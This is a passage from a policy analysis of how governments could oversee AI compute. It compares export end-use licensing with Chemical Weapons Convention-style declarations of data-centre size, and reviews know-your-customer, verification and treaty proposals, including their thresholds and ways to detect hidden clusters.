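Supporters say the rule addresses most of these problems, partly through the customer records that sellers must now collect from data centres. An operator that lies in those records creates evidence of wilfulness, and such evidence made the smuggling cases easier to bring. The records help less against a front company with convincing papers, because the operator may record it as the real customer in good faith.

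Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* reported that Nvidia told data centre operators to get at least 51 per cent of their business from non-Chinese companies. Nvidia's rule roughly follows BIS's majority test, so at a large site it is much weaker than the threshold in § 744.24.

If every large provider had to report its customers and the chips they rented, BIS could add up one laboratory's contracts across several companies, which no single provider can see in full. The new rule's monthly reports cover only shipments to American-headquartered companies in the five named countries. Extending them to all rentals would burden ordinary customers, and BIS would need staff to read the reports.

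Inspection is more practical than the size of the region suggests. Three data centres in Johor, Malaysia, hold about 94 per cent of the overseas compute that the research group Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. A few officers could visit all three regularly if Malaysia agreed. This concentration might not last, because customers who expect inspections have a reason to spread their compute across more sites.

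BIS's threatened trade penalties give host governments a reason to agree. The threat is strongest where data centres depend on American chips, and it is most likely to hurt operators who have followed the rules. It also gives those governments a reason to consider Chinese suppliers.

Enforcement can't stop China from using chips it makes itself. Haishi Li, an economist at Hong Kong University, told NPR that the controls would slow Chinese AI companies but give Chinese chip makers the whole domestic market (*U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips*). The Hindustan Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that DeepSeek has been training its next flagship model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei's planned chips still trail Nvidia's best on published specifications, and Chinese factories can't yet meet demand, so a Chinese laboratory that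 loses its rented chips is unlikely to find as many domestic ones in the near term.

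## Combining declarations with end-use licensing

End-use clauses don't cover a laboratory that trains a model in its own country on domestically made chips, because it has no foreign supplier who might need a licence. A declaration rule like the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention would cover it, provided the laboratory's own government had adopted the rule. But a declaration reveals little about purpose, and an end-use clause can cover a purchase too small for any size threshold, so each model could fill some of the other's gaps.

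| Point of comparison | End-use licensing | Routine declaration |
|---|---|---|
| What sets off the duty | Knowledge of a named use (in some US clauses, of a computer's size), or a notice from the authority | The size or output of the facility |
| Who must know what | The exporter must know about its customer | The operator must know its own facility |
| Sale or border crossing needed? | Nearly always | No |
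| Domestic facilities covered? | No | Yes, if the country has adopted the rule |
| What the authority learns | The details of single transactions | The address, owner and rough size of every declared site, but little about purpose |
| Cost to ordinary firms | Low, unless a customer raises a red flag | A regular form for each large site, and an occasional inspection |
| How an error shows itself | Through intelligence, a leak, or goods that turn up in the wrong place | Through records or inspections that contradict the form; for a site that files nothing, mainly through intelligence |

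A false statement about the size of a computing cluster is easier to catch than one about its end use, because the stated size has to match invoices, electricity bills and the number of racks in the data hall. A false statement of end use can go undetected for years.

### A 50-megawatt cluster under both models

Suppose a company builds a 50-megawatt cluster in its own country, buys chips with the H20's specifications from a domestic maker, and tells nobody what it trains. If the servers, network and cooling double the 400 watts each chip uses, the site runs 62,500 chips. Their aggregate TPP is 148 million, equal to about 9,300 H100s and 12 times the threshold in the US rule on rented compute. At 40 per cent utilisation, the company could match the estimated operations of DeepSeek-V3's final training run in about ten days. It would pass the EU's 10^25 threshold in a month and reach 10^26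 in just over ten months.

An end-use clause does not cover a domestic sale, because there is no export to license. This is true even if the customer announces that it is designing a pathogen. The government would have to use its criminal law on weapons instead.

An American supplier that knowingly exported the chips for use in a single hall in China, however, would need a licence under the supercomputer clause. At ordinary density, the 12,800 chips in 400 racks would already have a combined single-precision speed of 563 petaflops, above the threshold of 200. The same sale to a hall in Germany would normally need no licence.

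Under a declaration rule for sites above, say, 10 megawatts, a company would have to file a declaration regardless of how it intended to use the site. The authority would learn the address, the owner and the approximate computing power. Inspectors could count the chips, but it is less clear what else they should look for. The nearest AI counterpart to an illegal Schedule 1 chemical under the Chemical Weapons Convention would be an unreported training run above a set size, and treating that as a violation would require a second rule about how the chips are used.

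If the company filed nothing, its choice of less efficient chips would make it easier to find, because H100s with the same total TPP would need only about 13 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, judge that satellites can find most data centres above about 10 megawatts if the owner isn't hiding them. Sites of that size need large cooling towers, which are rare on small buildings. An image classifier they cite found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size.

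Electricity records are less conclusive. A steady 50-megawatt load could also be a smelter or a cryptocurrency mine, so someone would have to visit the site to find out. American officials have counted 137 cryptocurrency mines, with an average capacity of 75 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten also don't rule out that a determined owner could hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents (the number of H100s with the same computing power), though they think the upper end would be difficult.

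### What researchers have proposed

Two proposals would place duties on the companies that supply compute. Egan and Heim (2023) adapt banks' identity checks for these companies in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) would also have them help verify and enforce AI rules, as described in *Governing Through the Cloud*.

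Two more papers concern agreements between states. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how rivals could check each other's compliance with almost any rule on large-scale AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. The treaty would stop large training runs altogether, probably for decades.

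| Proposal | Threshold | Who reports | How a false report could come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim | Total operations at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model | Cloud providers, about high-risk customers | Information shared between providers, spot checks, whistleblowers |
| Heim and colleagues | Frontier training; the case study is Executive Order 14110, with its line of 10^26 operations | Compute providers, including firms that supply themselves | Billing and technical data that contradict the customer's account |
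| Baker and colleagues | Thousands of high-end chips, used for several months | Owners and users of the chips | Repeats of declared work, measurements of networks and power, staff interviews, intelligence |
| Scher and colleagues | Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | Governments, to an international body | On-site inspectors, sales records, challenge inspections, intelligence |

#### Customer checks

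Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so Egan and Heim propose that they convert each customer's billed chip-hours into total operations. A provider would receive warnings when a customer reached 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. The provider would cut off access if it had not finished its checks by the time the customer reached the threshold. The checks would cover the directors, the ultimate owners and the general purpose of the work. Providers would report customers that fitted a high-risk profile, for example because their funding was unclear or they wanted far more compute than current leading models need. Supplying compute above the threshold to a company on the Entity List would require a licence.

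The banking precedent shows how reporting rules can fail. American banks largely ignored their reporting duties for more than a decade, until regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985. Customers also learned to split large cash deposits to stay under the $10,000 reporting line, and an AI developer could split its training work among providers in the same way. Egan and Heim suggest that providers compare customer lists with a cryptographic method that reveals only the names they have in common. Competition law might restrict these comparisons, so they ask the government for guidance.

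The 50-megawatt company doesn't rent its compute, so a scheme limited to cloud providers would miss it. Egan and Heim would like to include firms that use their own compute but think this would probably need a new executive order. Heim and colleagues include these firms from the start, so that a developer can't avoid the rules by classing its training as internal. The company would then keep records on itself, and an outsider would have to check them.

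Heim and colleagues think providers could probably catch a customer that claimed to be running a finished model but was training one. But without access to code and data, a provider can't tell what kind of data the customer trained on, or whether it ran a required safety test.

#### Declared clusters

Baker and colleagues distinguish four ways to cheat: describing a job falsely, openly running a forbidden job and hoping nobody notices, running an undeclared job on a declared cluster, and hiding a cluster. A cheat will choose the easiest, so a scheme is about as strong as its weakest check. Inspectors could repeat part of a declared training run on a secure computer to see whether the run produced the declared model. They could also use power meters to estimate how hard the chips had worked and compare that with the total for the declared jobs.

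Much of the necessary equipment doesn't exist yet. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start with little preparation, but people could probably defeat the devices until researchers solve a long list of problems. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses one of these problems. An inspector would record a time-stamped digital fingerprint of all traffic entering and leaving a data centre, and the operator would later have to show that its declared jobs matched it. The method does nothing about undeclared clusters, a limit stated in the paper. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates ordinary inspections as usable today, but they take a lot of labour and can't monitor a site continuously.

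The MIRI draft is the most demanding. Within 120 days, each government would register every covered cluster, with its location, chip types, serial numbers and connections. It would then update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Training runs above 10^24 operations would be illegal, and those above 10^22 would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Scher and colleagues set the threshold for covered clusters at 16 H100-equivalents because a cluster that small would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24.

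The draft's limits also cover unlisted chips. A group of 107 H20s exceeds the limit on computing power, but 14 are enough to exceed the memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, since each H20 has 96 gigabytes.

Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can easily find sites with 100,000 H100-equivalents and can probably find those with 10,000. It is unclear whether sites with 1,000 could be found, and those with fewer than 100 may be very hard to find. Scher and colleagues' own threshold is far below 100, so enforcing it would depend more on sales records, police powers and informants than on satellites.

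Other proposals set higher thresholds. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, *A Narrow Path* would regulate clusters above 10^17 operations per second, and *Keep the Future Human* would start at 10^18. Those figures correspond to about 100 and 1,000 H100s.

### What an AI version of the OCPF rule could count

An AI declaration rule would need a quantity to replace tonnage. The main candidates are site power, computing power and networking. The thresholds below are illustrative, and the third column converts each into an equivalent number of H20s to show its effect on unlisted chips.

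| Quantity | Possible line | The line in H20s | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site power | 10 megawatts | 12,500 chips | Includes sites with no AI chips, and newer chips do more work per watt |
| Computing power of all chips, whatever their type | 1,000 H100-equivalents | 6,686 chips | Leaves out memory, and an owner can split a cluster |
| Networking | More than 25 gigabits a second between servers | Almost any cluster | Some training methods need much slower links |

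Power is the easiest to measure from outside, because the electricity company meters it. But 10 megawatts of H20s provide the computing power of about 1,900 H100s, while 10 megawatts of B200s, at roughly 1,000 watts a chip before overheads, provide that of about 11,400. A power threshold would therefore be strictest on the least efficient chips. It would also cover cryptocurrency mines and ordinary data centres.

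Converting every chip into H100-equivalents is closer to what matters. The figures come from data sheets and invoices, and an inspector can check them by counting chips. At 40 per cent utilisation, a cluster at the threshold of 1,000 H100-equivalents would need about 97 days for a training run the size of V3's, so the threshold would cover most companies able to train such a model in about three months. Like TPP, the conversion undervalues chips with fast or plentiful memory. Adding a memory limit in the MIRI draft's proportions, 80 gigabytes for each H100-equivalent, would lower the threshold to 834 H20s, which would cover many more companies that only run finished models.

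Network speed is a poor quantity to declare by itself, because most large clusters have links faster than the 25 gigabits a second in the MIRI draft, and a developer can train over slower ones. Sending all the parameters of a model the size of V3 over a 25-gigabit link takes about seven minutes at two bytes each, which is a tolerable delay if groups of chips work alone for hours between exchanges. Networking is more useful for deciding which chips count together. Baker and colleagues would instead count all the chips one organisation controls, wherever they are, which would also stop an owner from escaping declaration by dividing a cluster into ten small sites.

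The most workable rule would probably be to count computing power by owner and check it against electricity use. An operator that declared 1,500 H100-equivalents, all in H20s, should draw about 8 megawatts. If it drew 50, regulators would have reason to inspect it first.

The number of sites looks manageable. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, most of which did not hold AI chips. At the 2024 rate of 137 OCPF inspections a year, an AI agency could visit each of these sites once every two and a half to ten years. The estimate probably missed some sites, and companies have built many more since.

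### Using an end-use clause below the line

If the declaration threshold were 1,000 H100-equivalents, a company with 900 would not have to declare anything. The existing weapons clauses would still apply to exports to that company because they have no minimum size. Their weakness is that the seller rarely knows what a model is for.

Governments could make end-use controls easier for sellers to apply by adding a clause that defines the prohibited end use as "a site that should have declared itself and has not". Anyone exporting a large order of AI chips of any performance level, say 500 H100-equivalents or about 3,300 H20s, would ask the buyer for its declaration number and check it with the authority. A buyer below the declaration threshold would sign a statement of how much compute it already owned. An exporter would need a licence if it knew the statement was false or had not asked the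 buyer for this information. Whether a site should have declared itself would depend only on the project's size and location, which a seller can usually find out.

The register would also help officials write better notices. If suppliers reported that a trader in Dubai had bought 10,000 H20s in a year, and no declared site accounted for them, the authority could tell every supplier that further sales to that trader needed a licence. It would only have to show that the chips were missing from the register, not that they had a weapons purpose.

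The clause would also give foreign governments some influence over the 50-megawatt company. The company bought its chips at home, but it may need to import network switches, server processors or spare parts, and an exporter that knew the site was undeclared would need a licence to supply them. Foreign governments would lose this influence if the company could buy everything at home.

A declaration shouldn't count as clearance, however. The weapons clauses would have to apply unchanged to declared sites, or a laboratory working for a missile institute could present its registration number as proof that it was a legitimate user.

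### Objections

A size threshold would become outdated as the compute needed for a given capability falls, which is already a problem with fixed thresholds. If that compute falls by a factor of three a year, the rate that Scher and colleagues use, a threshold of 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to drop to about 330 after one year and 110 after two. Hidden sites are hardest to find in that range.

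A company that has to make a declaration faces only some paperwork and perhaps a site visit, so officials can set the declaration threshold much lower than the licensing threshold, and well below the level that worries them. The end-use clause gives some coverage below that. But neither stops the decline in the compute needed to reach a given capability, and Baker and colleagues concede that rules based on a fixed amount of compute probably can't prevent violations indefinitely. They see verification as a way to watch the newest capabilities while others prepare defences. The MIRI draft would go further and restrict research that makes training more efficient, which would be much more intrusive than a register of buildings.

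The need for a treaty is a harder objection, because a declaration rule, unlike an export clause, needs the consent of the states it monitors. But a government can start alone by requiring declarations at home or by demanding them from foreign buyers as a condition of supply. Until 2025, Executive Order 14110 required domestic declarations for large clusters, with a threshold of 10^20 operations a second, more than ten times the capacity of the 50-megawatt cluster. For foreign buyers, BIS already makes sellers collect customer records from data centres that want listed chips. Buyers who can do without American chips could ignore such a condition.

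To give the countries in between an incentive to join, the MIRI draft would let members trade AI chips with each other under a presumption of approval, while non-members would face a presumption of denial. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist. Another weakness is that the draft's executive council, initially the United States and China, must approve challenge inspections by consensus, so either government could apparently block an inspection of its own sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem because a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council vote against it.

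Companies will object that declarations expose their secrets, but how much they expose depends on what must be declared. Under the scheme Baker and colleagues describe, a declaration of use would include model weights, training data and code, which are among the most valuable things an AI company owns. A declaration of ownership would cover only the clusters. An enemy could use a list of data centres to choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. Governments could therefore begin by requiring declarations of ownership, with figures given in broad ranges, as they are for chemical plants.

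Checks on use could wait until the technology improves. Some chips already support confidential computing, which is meant to let one party run an agreed test on another's model without seeing the model. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried this with the AI company Anthropic, but Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break current versions.

The burden on ordinary data centres depends mostly on which quantity the law uses, but also on where it sets the threshold. A power threshold would cover a web-hosting company with 20 megawatts of ordinary servers, while a threshold based on the number of AI chips would exempt it. The MIRI threshold is sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, so it would cover many universities and carmakers. Egan and Heim expect their checks to affect only a handful of customers, all of them spending tens of millions of dollars. They also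 cite an estimate that American financial firms spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022, which is a reason for some caution about such forecasts.

Export licensing does very little to cover a company that buys its chips, builds its data centers and trains its models at home, so the duty to declare has to come from a domestic statute. The United States passed such a statute in 1998 to make its chemical companies comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention. Export licensing is useful for companies that must import their chips, which are probably still the majority outside the United States and China. If their own governments never adopt a declaration rule, the supplier may be the only one who asks them how large their site is.
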